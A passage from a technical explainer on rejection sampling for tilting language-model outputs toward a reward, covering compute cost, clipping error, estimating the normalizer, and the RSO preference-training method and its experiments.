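and the average number of draws is b times that, because the last batch usually contains draws the sampler did not need. For the example with E, where M = 800:

| Batch size | Mean rounds | Mean draws |
|---|---|---|
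| 1 | 800 | 800 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 851 |
| 800 | 1.58 | 1,265 |
| 3,682 | 1.01 | 3,719 |

Drawing in batches of 100 cuts the number of rounds by almost 99% but requires 6% more draws. Increasing the batch size from 800 to 3,682 saves about half a round on average but nearly triples the compute. A round can also take longer than a typical single draw, because the sampler may have to wait for the longest response in the batch.

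Total compute depends on the average length of all the draws, including the rejected ones. If the reference policy's responses average 500 tokens, M = 800 means generating 400,000 tokens and calling the reward model 800 times for one answer. A server can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every draw. Liu and colleagues generated 64 candidates per training prompt for an approximate version of the sampler, and found that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time. They could spread this work over many servers and needed to do it only once per prompt, whereas a chat service would need new draws for every request.

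Each prompt also has its own M, and the prompts with the largest M dominate the average. If M is 6 for 99 prompts and 10,000 for the hundredth, an exact sample takes about 106 draws per prompt on average. A batch of 30 draws would nearly always produce an accepted sample for any of the first 99 prompts, but the hundredth would need more than 300 such batches on average.

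## Unknown bound, unknown normalizer and the effect of clipping

For most prompts, a developer knows neither the highest reward r_max nor the normalizer Z, which both appear in the formula M = exp(r_max/β)/Z. The acceptance test may stop being exact if r_max is unknown. The test still works without Z, but the developer can't predict how many samples it will take to get an acceptance.

### What Z is needed for

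Z cancels out of the acceptance test. The textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* advises doing the remaining arithmetic on a log scale. This matters for language models because at β = 0.01 a reward of 8 gives exp(800), which is too large for ordinary floating-point numbers.

A developer needs Z to predict the number of draws, to state a limit as a density ratio instead of a reward, and to measure how far an approximate sampler is from the target. For example, clipping density ratios at 100 means setting the reward limit to β·log(100·Z), which requires an estimate of Z. An error in that estimate only changes the ratio at which the sampler clips. If the estimate is a tenth of the true Z, the sampler clips at 10 instead of 100.

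*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) replaces the KL penalty with one whose optimal density ratio is (r − λ)/β when that is positive and zero otherwise. Unlike the normalizer under the KL penalty, λ is subtracted from the reward and doesn't cancel, so the algorithm has to estimate it from a batch of draws before it can test any of them.

### A reward limit set too low

Now suppose that the developer sets the reward limit at b, and that some responses score higher. For those responses exp((r − b)/β) is above one, so the sampler always accepts them. The acceptance probability becomes

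min(1, exp((r(x, y) − b)/β))

*Quantum Inspired Training for Boltzmann Machines* (2015) used such a rule to train a type of neural network whose normalizer is also a sum too large to compute. Eikema and colleagues applied the idea to language models and called it quasi-rejection sampling.

As a density ratio, the limit is c = exp(b/β)/Z. The chance that one round draws y and accepts it is

π_ref · min(1, exp((r − b)/β)) = min(π_β, c·π_ref) / c

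Let S be the sum of min(π_β, c·π_ref) over all responses. It is at most one, because the target probabilities sum to one and clipping can only lower them. The acceptance rate is S/c, the mean number of draws is k = c/S, and the accepted responses follow the clipped target:

π_clip(y|x) = min(π_β(y|x), c·π_ref(y|x)) / S

This is also the tilted target for a different reward, min(r, b), which gives every response scoring above b the same reward. The sampler is exact for min(r, b).

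### The error from clipping

Total variation distance equals the total shortfall, meaning the probability that the output distribution takes away from some responses and gives to others. Below the clip, π_clip is π_β/S, which is at least π_β, so these responses lose nothing. Only responses above the clip can lose probability, and together they cannot lose more than they had:

TV(π_β, π_clip) ≤ target probability of all responses with a density ratio above c

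This limit on the error is the main theorem of Eikema and colleagues. It overstates the error because responses above the clip keep part of their probability. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses a tighter limit that subtracts c·π_ref for each of these responses.

The formula for π_clip also gives the exact error. A response above the clip ends up with probability k·π_ref, where k is the mean number of draws, so

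TV(π_β, π_clip) = Σ_y max(0, π_β(y|x) − k·π_ref(y|x))

No other rule that examines complete draws one at a time can do better than clipping for the same average number of draws. The proof that an exact sampler needs M draws also shows that a sampler averaging k draws cannot return any response with more than k times its reference probability. Every such sampler therefore has at least the shortfall in this formula, and clipping's shortfall is exactly that amount. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves a similar limit for a fixed number of draws.

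In the five-response example, response E has a reward of 8 and a reference probability of 0.0001, and it raised the cost of an exact sample from 5.9 draws to 800. Lowering the limit to 3, the reward of the next-best response, restores the old cost:

| Reward limit b | Mean draws | E's share of the output | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9 | 0.06% | 0.079 |
| 5 | 43 | 0.4% | 0.076 |
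| 6 | 116 | 1.2% | 0.068 |
| 7 | 310 | 3.1% | 0.049 |
| 8 | 800 | 8.0% | 0 |

Intermediate limits are a poor compromise. The sampler accepts E whenever it appears, so E's share of the output is 0.0001 times the mean number of draws, and each further percentage point takes another 100 draws on average. A developer who cares about E should probably set the limit high enough to give E its full share, and one who doesn't should clip at 3.

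A total variation error of 0.079 is small for most purposes. The probability of any event changes by at most eight percentage points, and the KL-regularized objective falls only from 1.315 to 1.236. But total variation distance limits only the absolute change in an event's probability, so a rare event can still lose most of its probability. If E is the one correct proof, for example, its share drops from one output in 12.5 to one in 1,700.

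### A Gaussian example

Rewards usually thin out gradually at the top instead of ending in one isolated response. Suppose rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation 2β. The log density ratio is then also normal, with standard deviation 2. Its mean is −2 under the reference policy and +2 under the target, so the target's KL divergence from the reference is 2. M is infinite, as in the earlier example with normal rewards.

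| Clip c | Mean draws | Target probability above the clip | Actual total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| e² ≈ 7.4 | 11 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 105 | 9.6% | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 1,003 | 0.7% | 0.003 |

The first row clips at exp(KL), the lower bound on the number of proposals an exact sample needs on average. Half of the target's probability mass lies above that level, so clipping there gives a rough approximation at best. With a clip of 1,000, it would take thousands of samples to tell the output from the target.

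Stronger optimization makes this approach impractical. When the reward spread is 2β, a clip of about 775 leaves 1% of the target's probability mass above it. If the developer halves β, the spread becomes 4β, and keeping that fraction at 1% requires a clip of about 33 million.

These figures depend on knowing the shape of the reward distribution. Block and Polyanskiy prove a limit that requires only the KL divergence. The target probability above a clip c is at most 2·KL/log(c/2), which is 64% for a clip of 1,000 in this example. The true probability is 0.7%. The average density ratio under the target gives a better limit, because the probability above c is at most that average divided by c. The average here is e⁴, or about 55, so the limit is 5.5%. Both limits are loose here because they hold for any reward distribution, including ones with much heavier tails.

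### Experiments with quasi-rejection sampling

Eikema and colleagues first tested their method on the two Poisson distributions described earlier, with means of 10 and 11. They drew 10 million numbers in each of five runs and tried clips from 0.5 to 4. Exact rejection sampling is impossible in this case, but at an acceptance rate of 0.25, or four draws per accepted sample on average, the estimated total variation distance from the target was below 0.0001. A direct calculation agrees, since a clip of 4 affects only counts of 26 or more, which make up about 0.008% of the target.

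Most of their language-model experiments also changed the proposal. They sampled from models that others had fine-tuned towards each target, or from GPT-2 with a suggestive prompt, and corrected for the change by including the ratio of the original model's probability to the proposal's in the acceptance test.

For texts containing "Wikileaks", the fine-tuned model was the best proposal tested. It reached very small errors at a higher acceptance rate than plain GPT-2's 0.0001. Prompts also helped, though some worked much better than others.

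For the biography target, in which everyone is a scientist and half are women, 69% of the fine-tuned proposal's biographies were about scientists and 27% were about women. At an acceptance rate of 0.1, clipping raised these shares to 99.7% and 44.8%, with an estimated total variation distance of 0.27. At 0.001, the shares were 99.8% and 49.5%.

At ten draws per sample, the fine-tuned proposal is clearly better than the original biography model, which would leave an error of about 0.82 by the error formula above. At high accuracy, the original model needs fewer draws. Exact sampling from it takes only about 360 draws per sample, compared with 1,000 for the fine-tuned proposal at its most accurate reported setting. A trained proposal makes good responses more common on average, but it can make some of them rarer than they were under the original model, which gives those responses very high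 density ratios.

The aim of a third experiment was to sample paraphrases that GPT-2 scores as fluent, with machine translation into German and back as the proposal. At an acceptance rate of 0.00001, the estimated error was near zero for one sentence but still 0.20 and 0.42 for two others.

### Estimating Z, the cost and the error from the same draws

All these error figures are estimates, because nobody can sum over every possible text. The method behind them is importance sampling, which draws from one distribution and weights the draws to represent another. Draw n responses from the reference policy, compute w_i = exp(r_i/β) for each, and let W = exp(b/β) be the weight at the limit. Then

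Z ≈ average of w_i

Z_b ≈ average of min(w_i, W)

acceptance rate ≈ Z_b / W

target probability above the limit ≈ (sum of w_i over draws with r_i > b) / (sum of all w_i)

total variation distance ≈ ½ · average of | w_i/Z − min(w_i, W)/Z_b |

A developer can use one batch of draws to evaluate every possible limit, then plot error against compute and choose a point on the curve. Eikema and colleagues used a million draws per proposal for their language-model curves. A developer can also reuse the draws as candidates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses the same responses to estimate its normalizer and run its acceptance test.

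### When the draws miss the tail

The five-response example shows this method's weakness. A batch of 1,000 draws has a 90% chance of containing no E. In a typical such batch, the estimate of Z is about 3.43, the highest observed reward is 3, and an exact sample appears to take 5.9 draws on average. The estimated error from a limit of 3 is zero. In fact, Z is 3.73, an exact sample takes 800 draws on average, and the error is 0.079.

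If E does turn up once among the 1,000 draws, the estimates are too high. That single draw makes up 47% of the total weight, so E's estimated share of the target is 47% instead of 8%. Batches of this size therefore give a share of either zero or at least 47%. Reliable estimates require enough draws to see E many times, which means 100,000 or more.

Missing the tail makes the estimate of Z only 8% too low, because E contributes 8% of Z, but it makes the estimate of M too low by a factor of 137. The estimated acceptance rate at a chosen limit barely changes, because it is an average of numbers between 0 and 1 and no single draw can dominate it. A developer can therefore trust a forecast of how many draws a clipped sampler will need, but has much less reason to trust a forecast of its error.

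The estimated error also tends to be too low. When the limit is the highest reward in the batch, no draw lies above it, so the estimated error is exactly zero whatever the true error is. The paraphrase results therefore deserve caution. At an acceptance rate of 0.00001, a million draws yield about ten accepted responses, so the estimates depend on a few texts, and an error near zero may only mean that the batch contained nothing above the limit.

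#### How many draws an estimate takes

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that roughly exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient for importance sampling. Sufficiency requires the log density ratio to stay close to its average under the target. The five-response example breaks this condition. Its KL is 0.947, so exp(KL) is about 2.6 draws, but 8% of the target has a log density ratio of 6.7. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the same theorem to rare events, explains that the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the weights, which dampens the influence of rare, large weights.

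A common check is to estimate the variance from the draws themselves and stop when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this check is unsound. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the check will very probably have passed, whatever the two distributions are. That sample size is astronomically large in their proof, so their worked example is more persuasive in practice. The example is equivalent to 100 coin tosses with a reward for each head, chosen so that the target produces heads 70% of the time. The KL is 8.2, so about 3,700 draws are needed. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even at sample sizes where the actual error was large, because typical draws all have tiny weights that differ little from one another.

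They propose instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated batches, with 1% as a possible threshold. This ratio doesn't require Z, and it correctly flagged the small samples in the coin example. In the five-response example, the largest share in a single batch of 1,000 draws without E is 0.6%, which passes. The average over many batches is about 5%, which fails, but only because that many draws are enough to include E.

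Even averaging doesn't always help, as Chatterjee and Diaconis show with a counterexample. There are a million equally likely responses, and the target gives one of them half of its probability and spreads the other half evenly over all of them. A batch of 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss the special response. Every draw then has the same weight and the largest share is 0.1%, so the sample looks perfect even though half the target is missing.

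No calculation on the draws can rule this out, since the missing responses do not appear in them. One remedy is to take more draws. Eikema and colleagues compared their predictions with 50,000 accepted samples at several acceptance rates and found that the feature shares matched closely. At a rate of 0.001, that takes about 50 million draws, fifty times as many as the estimates used, so the comparison is a meaningful check, although it still uses the same proposal. Another remedy is to score responses from elsewhere, such as a stronger model or a policy trained on the same reward. If such a response scores far above everything in the batch and the reference policy can produce it, the limit is too low.

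### Using the highest reward so far

The obvious substitute for an unknown r_max is the highest reward among the draws so far. *Empirical supremum rejection sampling* (Caffo, Booth and Davison, 2002) analyzes a sampler that uses this substitute. The sampler tests each draw against the current estimate of r_max, then raises the estimate if the draw exceeded it, and continues this way from one accepted sample to the next.

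Suppose a sampler that estimates the bound from its candidates runs alongside an ordinary sampler that knows the true bound, and both receive the same candidates and random numbers. If the highest density ratio is finite and some response attains it, as is the case for a language model with a length limit, their outputs differ only finitely many times, because the estimated bound is correct once the first sampler has drawn the top-scoring response. Long-run averages over its output therefore converge to their true values.

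The sampler returns only finitely many responses from a clipped target, but that number can be large. In the five-response example, E first appears after 10,000 draws on average. Until then the limit is at most 3, so the sampler returns roughly 1,700 responses, almost all of them from the clipped target. After that, each response takes 800 draws.

Caffo and colleagues measured the early errors on a small statistical model with two proposals, one with an acceptance rate above 85% and one with a rate of 2%. In runs of two simulations, the sampler wrongly accepted 10% of candidates on average with the first proposal and 77% with the second. In runs of 100, it wrongly accepted close to zero with the first and 7% with the second. A modified version, which sets the limit at an estimated upper confidence bound instead of the highest value seen, cut the 7% to 1%. That estimate assumes that the log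 density ratio has a single smooth peak. There is little reason to expect one among texts, where an isolated response like E can score far above all the others.

They also offer a test for an infinite bound, which checks whether the largest log density ratios have a heavier tail than an exponential distribution. The test would probably miss the Gaussian example, where the bound is infinite but the tail is lighter than exponential. In that example, the running maximum never settles. After 1,000 draws it typically corresponds to a clip of around 65, with 14% of the target distribution above it, and after a million draws to a clip of around 1,800, with 0.3% above it.

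The same numbers apply to limits based on reward quantiles, such as those of Madhow and colleagues, who choose limits that only a small fraction δ of reference draws exceed. In the Gaussian example, if one reference draw in 1,000 exceeds the limit, so does 14% of the target, because the target gives more weight to high-reward responses. Their error guarantee therefore multiplies δ by a factor that grows with the spread of the rewards.

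The main obstacle for language models is that every prompt has its own r_max, so the running maximum restarts for each prompt. Caffo and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable for drawing only one sample. They suggest starting the limit at the first candidate's density ratio, so that candidate always passes. A chat service that returned one response per prompt this way would serve unmodified samples from the reference policy.

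Drawing a batch before accepting anything avoids this problem. The training method of Liu and colleagues, for example, takes its limit from the highest reward among a prompt's candidates. Eikema and colleagues describe a version that keeps revising its decisions as draws arrive. The condition u < exp((r − b)/β) is the same as

r − β·log u > b

so the program can store the left-hand side for each draw and accept the draws whose stored value exceeds the limit. When a new draw raises the limit, the program removes earlier acceptances that no longer qualify, using their original random numbers. The user also sets a minimum acceptance rate, and the limit never rises above the level that keeps this share of the draws. With 1,000 draws and a minimum of 1%, for instance, the program keeps about ten responses or more. This bounds the cost in advance, but the limit still cannot exceed the highest reward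 drawn so far, so the output can still lack a tail that the draws have missed.

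## Statistical rejection sampling optimization with an estimated bound

In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO), which uses the acceptance test from rejection sampling to choose data for preference training. RSO draws candidate responses from the reference policy, keeps a few that should resemble draws from the tilted target, and trains a new policy on pairs of them. Because the highest possible reward is unknown, RSO uses the highest reward among the candidates instead.

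### Why the source of the pairs might matter

RSO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), another 2023 method, which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO starts by rearranging the formula for the tilted target to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Predicted preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards, so log Z drops out:

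P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · log[ π_β(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β · log[ π_β(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] )

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts a difference in reward into a probability. DPO replaces π_β with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy to maximize the likelihood of the observed preferences.

Liu and colleagues treat this as estimating the distribution π_β, so they want training pairs drawn from π_β itself. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) repeats the argument and describes RSO as a correction to the data distribution.

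The argument is weaker than it sounds, because the preference formula holds for any pair of responses, whatever their source. Xiong and colleagues show that with unlimited data, DPO recovers the target distribution as long as the dataset covers every response the target can produce, even if the pairs don't follow that distribution. The source of the pairs matters in practice because datasets are finite and networks fit best where they have the most data.

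In the three-response toy case from the start, with β = 0.25, the target gives response C a probability of 84%, while the reference policy gives it 1%. Only 2% of pairs from the reference policy compare C with another response, compared with 27% of pairs from the target. But another 70% of the target's pairs compare C with itself, and the policy learns nothing from those. The most informative pairs may therefore follow neither distribution. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as an experiment design problem, in which a developer generates a large pool of candidates and uses a limited labeling budget on the most useful comparisons.

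### From human comparisons to training pairs

The RSO pipeline has six steps:

1. Train a reward model on human comparisons. It reads a prompt and two responses, and estimates the probability that people prefer the first.
2. For each training prompt, draw 64 candidates from the reference policy, at a decoding temperature of 0.7 with top-k at 40.
3. Choose one candidate at random as a baseline with a score of zero. Score every other candidate by its log-odds of beating the baseline.
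4. Run the acceptance test, with β = 0.5, until it has kept 8 candidates.
5. Arrange the 8 into four pairs, and let the reward model pick the better response in each.
6. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO's loss or a similar one.

A candidate that beats the baseline 88% of the time scores about 2, and at β = 0.5 each additional point multiplies a response's weight by e², or 7.4. If the reward model is perfectly consistent, changing the baseline shifts every score by the same amount and does not affect the acceptance test. A real model may not be, and a poor baseline increases the effect of its errors. If most candidates beat the baseline easily, their estimated probabilities of winning are close to 1, where a change from 99% to 99.9% raises a response's weight about a hundredfold.

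The reward model in the experiments was an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. It matched human judgments on 73% of held-out comparisons of summaries and 70% of comparisons of chat responses. RSO uses this model both to choose the candidates and to label the pairs.

DPO's derivation sets the temperature of the loss in step 6 equal to β, but Liu and colleagues set it separately, to 0.05. If the labels follow the preference formula and training reaches its optimum, the trained policy is the tilted target at a temperature of 0.05, while the sampler's target has a temperature of 0.5. Even an exact sampler would then draw pairs from a much milder target than the one the loss defines. Xiong and colleagues also set the sampler's temperature above the loss's, because it worked better. RSO's settings therefore come more from tuning than from the likelihood argument.

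### The selection algorithm on a small list

The selection in step 4 works in passes. At the start of each pass, the program finds the highest reward on the list. It then goes through the candidates in order, draws a new random number u for each, and accepts a candidate if

u < exp((r − highest reward on the list)/β)

After each pass, the algorithm removes the accepted candidates, finds the highest reward among those left and starts again. It stops as soon as it has enough responses, even in the middle of a pass.

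Some text copies of the paper's Python code are missing a "continue" line, so they appear to accept a candidate when u is above the threshold. The paper's description and proof use the opposite rule. The reversed rule would never accept the top-scoring candidate, since its threshold is 1 and u is always lower.

Suppose the program must keep three of six candidates, with β = 0.5:

| Candidate | Reward | Threshold, pass 1 | u | Result | Threshold, pass 2 | u | Result |
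|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.45 | rejected | 0.202 | 0.13 | accepted |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.301 | 0.62 | rejected | 1.000 | 0.54 | accepted |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.015 | 0.08 | rejected | 0.050 | – | not reached |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.000 | 0.71 | accepted | – | – | removed |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.247 | 0.35 | rejected | 0.819 | – | not reached |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.091 | 0.88 | rejected | 0.301 | – | not reached |

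The program returns candidates 4, 1 and 2. Candidate 1's chance of acceptance rose from 6% in the first pass to 20% in the second because removing candidate 4 lowered the highest reward from 1.6 to 1.0. Candidate 5 has a much higher reward than candidate 1 but is not returned because it comes later in the list. The list is in order of generation, so this favors no particular kind of response.

### How far 64 candidates are from exact sampling

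Liu and colleagues prove that as the number of candidates goes to infinity, the algorithm can return the required number of distinct samples from the target. The proof is essentially the same as when the bound is known, because an unlimited list of candidates contains the true highest reward. With 64 candidates, the output differs from exact sampling in several ways.

First, the highest of 64 rewards is usually below the true maximum, so the test clips the density ratio of any response with a higher reward. In the earlier example, where rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2β, about 38% of the target distribution's probability typically lies above the best of 64 draws.

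The second difference from exact sampling is RSO's fixed quota. An exact sampler accepts a varying number of candidates, and for some rewards it rejects nearly all of them. RSO always keeps 8 of 64 by retesting rejected candidates against a lower maximum reward. If a developer asked for all 64, RSO would eventually accept every one, and the output would just be a sample from the reference policy.

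The quota also limits how far RSO can move the distribution. RSO draws eight responses for each one it keeps, and no sampler with that budget can raise a response's probability more than eightfold. Response E in the five-response example would make up at most 0.08% of the output, compared with 8% of the target.

Whether this matters depends on the spread of the rewards. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of β, the eightfold limit alone forces a total variation distance of only about 0.02 from the target. With a standard deviation of 2β, it forces a distance of at least 0.32.

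Finally, the 8 responses are not independent draws. The program always accepts the best remaining candidate when it reaches it, then removes that candidate from the list. Eight independent draws from the toy target at β = 0.25 would contain response C six or seven times on average, but RSO returns it at most once. This helps when making pairs because it avoids comparing a response with itself.

The published code also merges identical candidates, which discards information about how often the reference policy produces each one. The theorem does not cover this merging. In the toy case at β = 1, the first response the code accepts is A about 13% of the time, even with unlimited candidates, whereas A has a probability of 74% under the target. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so merging probably has little effect on summaries and chat responses.

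#### The limits of high and low β

In RSO, β controls how strongly the program selects for high scores. As β approaches zero, each pass accepts only the best remaining candidate, so the program returns the 8 highest-scoring of the 64 candidates. This is top-k selection, and keeping one response instead of 8 gives best-of-n. As β grows without limit, the program accepts every candidate it checks and returns the first 8 on the list.

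Liu and colleagues conclude that top-k selection is a special case of statistical rejection sampling. This is true of their algorithm on a finite list. At β = 0, the exact sampler instead keeps drawing until the reference policy produces its best possible response.

### The 2023 experiments

Liu and colleagues tested RSO on the Reddit TL;DR summarization dataset and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. They started from a 770-million-parameter T5 model and compared three sources of training pairs. The first was the original human comparisons, as in ordinary DPO. The second was 8 unfiltered responses from the reference policy, labeled by the reward model. The third was the 8 responses selected by RSO, labeled by the same reward model.

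The researchers used PaLM 2-L, a larger Google model, to judge each policy's output against the dataset's target text. They repeated the comparison with an 11-billion-parameter policy. They also showed crowdworkers one response from each small policy and asked which of the three was best.

| Task and measure | Human pairs (DPO) | Unfiltered responses | RSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, judge win rate | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
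| Summaries, larger policy | 85.0% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| Summaries, chosen as best by people | 21% | 10% | 48% |
| Dialogue, judge win rate | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Dialogue, larger policy | 52.8% | 66.8% | 70.3% |
| Dialogue, chosen as best by people | 15% | 22% | 31% |

RSO comes first in every row, but the comparison with DPO overstates the value of the sampler. Most of the improvement on dialogue comes from replacing the human pairs with new responses and labels, which raises the small policy's win rate by 15.6 percentage points, while the acceptance test adds 1.4 points. Replacing the pairs changes the responses and the labels together, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

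The human ratings are more favorable to the sampler. On summaries, people chose RSO's output nearly five times as often as output from the policy trained on unfiltered responses. Unlike the judge, they also preferred DPO to that policy. Three raters assessed each example, and the majority decided. The paper gives no margins of error for these shares.

Two features of the setup may favor methods that use the reward model. The researchers selected each policy's best checkpoint by its win rate according to that model. They also report tuning the loss temperature only with RSO's pairs, so another value might have suited DPO better.

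#### Using all 64 candidates

RSO uses 64 candidates, while the unfiltered version uses 8, so the extra candidates could explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues tested this on summaries by training on all 64, paired either in a single round of comparisons or through a knockout tournament. The tournament produces more pairs, and its later rounds compare good responses with each other.

| Responses | Single round | Whole tournament |
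|---|---|---|
| 8 unfiltered | 68.5% | 68.6% |
| 8 selected by RSO | 71.9% | 71.7% |
| 64 unfiltered | 68.8% | 71.1% |

Drawing more candidates helps little without selection, but with a tournament, 64 unfiltered responses come within 0.8 points of RSO. This gap is weak evidence that RSO's selection is better, because the paper reports judge win rates of both 69.0% and 68.5% for what appears to be the same unfiltered setting. The policy may simply benefit from comparisons between good responses, which would explain the results more simply than closeness to the target. RSO is more practical because it needs four pairs per prompt, while the tournament produces 63.

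#### Varying β

Liu and colleagues also tried sampler temperatures of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on summaries, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate according to the reward model. Top-8 selection (temperature 0) therefore did worse than less strict selection, even when judged by the same reward model it uses to select responses. This may be because the top 8 responses have similar scores, so the pairs offer little contrast and the labels are less reliable.

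None of these experiments includes exact samples from the target, so they cannot show whether getting closer to the target would help. The β test shows that an intermediate amount of selection worked best on one task, but any other rule that mixed high-scoring and average responses might have done as well.

#### Cost

For each prompt, RSO generates 64 responses and calls the reward model 67 times, 63 to score candidates against the baseline and four to label pairs. Each call produces a single token, which helps keep this stage below a tenth of total training time. DPO on human pairs needs neither the generation nor the reward model. But proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, uses four networks during training, while RSO trains with only the policy.

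### Replication and multi-step sampling

Xiong and colleagues repeated the comparison with Open-LLaMA-3B-V2. They treated the scores of a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, so they could measure it directly. The average true reward was 2.15 for DPO and 2.25 for RSO. GPT-4 compared the two on 100 prompts and preferred RSO on 36 and DPO on 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. RSO's responses were also about 14% longer on average, and many reward models favor longer responses. The replication supports at most a small advantage for RSO, although the DPO baseline was unusually strong because the researchers chose its checkpoint by true reward.

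They also warn that RSO can do worse than DPO when the acceptance rate is very low, because a fixed number of candidates then cannot approximate the target. Their remedy, multi-step RSO, lowers β in stages. Moving from a target with temperature β₁ to one with a lower temperature β₂ requires an acceptance probability of

exp( (r − r_max) · (1/β₂ − 1/β₁) )

Each stage's test is less strict than a single test for the whole distance. In their example, where the single test has an acceptance rate of e^(−10), they estimate that each of eleven stages would accept about 40% of draws.

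Splitting rejection sampling into stages does not by itself make it more efficient, because the stages' acceptance rates multiply to give the original rate (0.40^11 is roughly e^(−10)). Staging reduces the number of samples needed only when a policy is trained after each stage, so that the next stage can draw directly from it. However, each trained policy only approximates its target, and its errors carry into later stages uncorrected.

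In the experiment, multi-step RSO with three stages, at β = 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, raised the true reward to 2.59, with responses about as long as DPO's. On prompts from a different dataset, GPT-4 preferred multi-step RSO 35 times and DPO 14 times, with 51 ties. The sampler kept two of eight candidates and used a temperature of 3, so a candidate one point below the best passes 72% of the time. Such a mild filter can't account for much of the gain, which more likely comes from training repeatedly on fresh responses from an improving policy.

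### Later uses of the acceptance test

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, apply the test to pairs instead of single responses. Their aim is to train a shopping assistant, built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, to skip written reasoning when a request is easy. The reward is 1 for a correct action, minus a penalty for each sentence of reasoning, and the penalty is larger on prompts the model usually gets right. With Δ for the difference in reward within a pair, the method accepts the pair with probability

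exp( (Δ − Δ_max) / β )

This favors pairs with a clear winner. The accepted responses no longer approximate the tilted target, because the worse response in each pair also becomes more likely to have a low reward.

| β | Pairs kept | Correct actions | Requests with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 84.1% | 50.6% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 86.3% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 89.2% | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 89.7% | 17.0% |
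| near 0 | 10% | 90.0% | 13.0% |

Strict selection was at least as accurate here as a milder random filter, and needed far less training data. This does not contradict the β test in the RSO paper, because the two methods select differently. Near β = 0, RSO keeps the best responses, whose scores are close together, while Ge and colleagues keep the pairs whose scores are furthest apart. Both results suggest that contrast within pairs matters. But selection alone was not enough. When Ge and colleagues removed the loss term that rewards high probability for the preferred response, accuracy at β = 0.1 fell to 63.8% and the model reasoned on every request.

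They also describe a version for reinforcement learning on groups of responses. It accepts every response with an above-average reward and accepts the others with a probability that decreases the further their reward is below the average. In effect, this clips the density ratios at the value corresponding to the group's average reward.

*Jackpot* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies statistical rejection to a different target, the token distribution of a large model being trained with reinforcement learning. Generating responses takes most of the computation in this training, so a smaller model generates them instead. The method then accepts each token with probability min(1, p/(λq)), where p is its probability under the larger model, q is its probability under the smaller one, and λ controls how many tokens are rejected. Exact sampling would need λ to be at least as large as the largest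 ratio p/q. With vocabularies of over 100,000 tokens, a few rare tokens can make that ratio enormous, so the researchers set λ lower.

This is the same clipping rule as in quasi-rejection sampling. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a given acceptance rate, the rule minimizes the KL divergence between the distribution of accepted tokens and the larger model's distribution. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model generated text for training an 8-billion-parameter one, training stayed stable and performed comparably to ordinary training for up to 300 steps. The program excludes rejected tokens from the loss but leaves them in the text, so later tokens still follow context that the small model wrote.

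Other recent work on DPO selects pairs more simply. In one setup, *BEACON* (2025) draws 16 responses per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. *Q-Reflector* (2026) pairs responses that reach the correct verdict with responses that reach the wrong one, and calls this "rejection-sampled DPO" although it uses no exponential acceptance test. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares ways of selecting pairs when the policy generates new responses during training, with the prompts and training budget held fixed, and finds that random selection is a strong baseline. A sampler that corrects for an outdated policy helps less when candidates already come from an up-to-date one.

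## Choosing one response from a fixed number of draws

Statistical rejection sampling optimization keeps several candidates for training, but a chat service has to return a single answer. It also can't keep drawing indefinitely until a response is accepted, so suppose it can draw only n responses and must return one of them. The ordinary acceptance test may reject all n, and the output then depends on how the service chooses among the rejected responses.

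### A limit on every selection rule

A selection rule can use the rewards, random numbers and anything else known about the draws, as long as it returns one of them. Take any set S of responses. The rule returns a member of S only if some draw j lies in S and the rule picks that draw, so

P(output in S) = Σ_j P(draw j is in S and the rule picks it)

≤ Σ_j P(draw j is in S)

= n · π_ref(S)

No rule can therefore give an event more than n times its reference probability. An earlier proof gave a similar limit for samplers that examine draws one at a time, whereas this one also covers rules that see the whole batch before choosing. Block and Polyanskiy combine it with the definition of total variation distance to get a minimum error:

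TV(π_β, output) ≥ Σ_y max(0, π_β(y|x) − n · π_ref(y|x))

Only responses with a density ratio above n contribute to this sum, and they lose only part of their target probability. A response with a density ratio of 2n must lose at least half, and one with a ratio of 10n must lose at least nine tenths.

In the five-response example, the rare response E has a density ratio of 800 and makes up 8% of the target. With 64 draws, no rule can return E more than 0.64% of the time, so the error is at least 0.074. The minimum error is about the same in the Gaussian example where rewards have a standard deviation of 2β, but the error is spread over many good responses.

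For a single response the limit is slightly stricter, because a rule can't return a response that wasn't drawn. In the four-response example, the top response D has a reference probability of 0.05, so it appears among four draws with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Its probability under the target is 29.3%, so every rule that uses four draws has an error of at least 0.107.

### How many draws a small error takes

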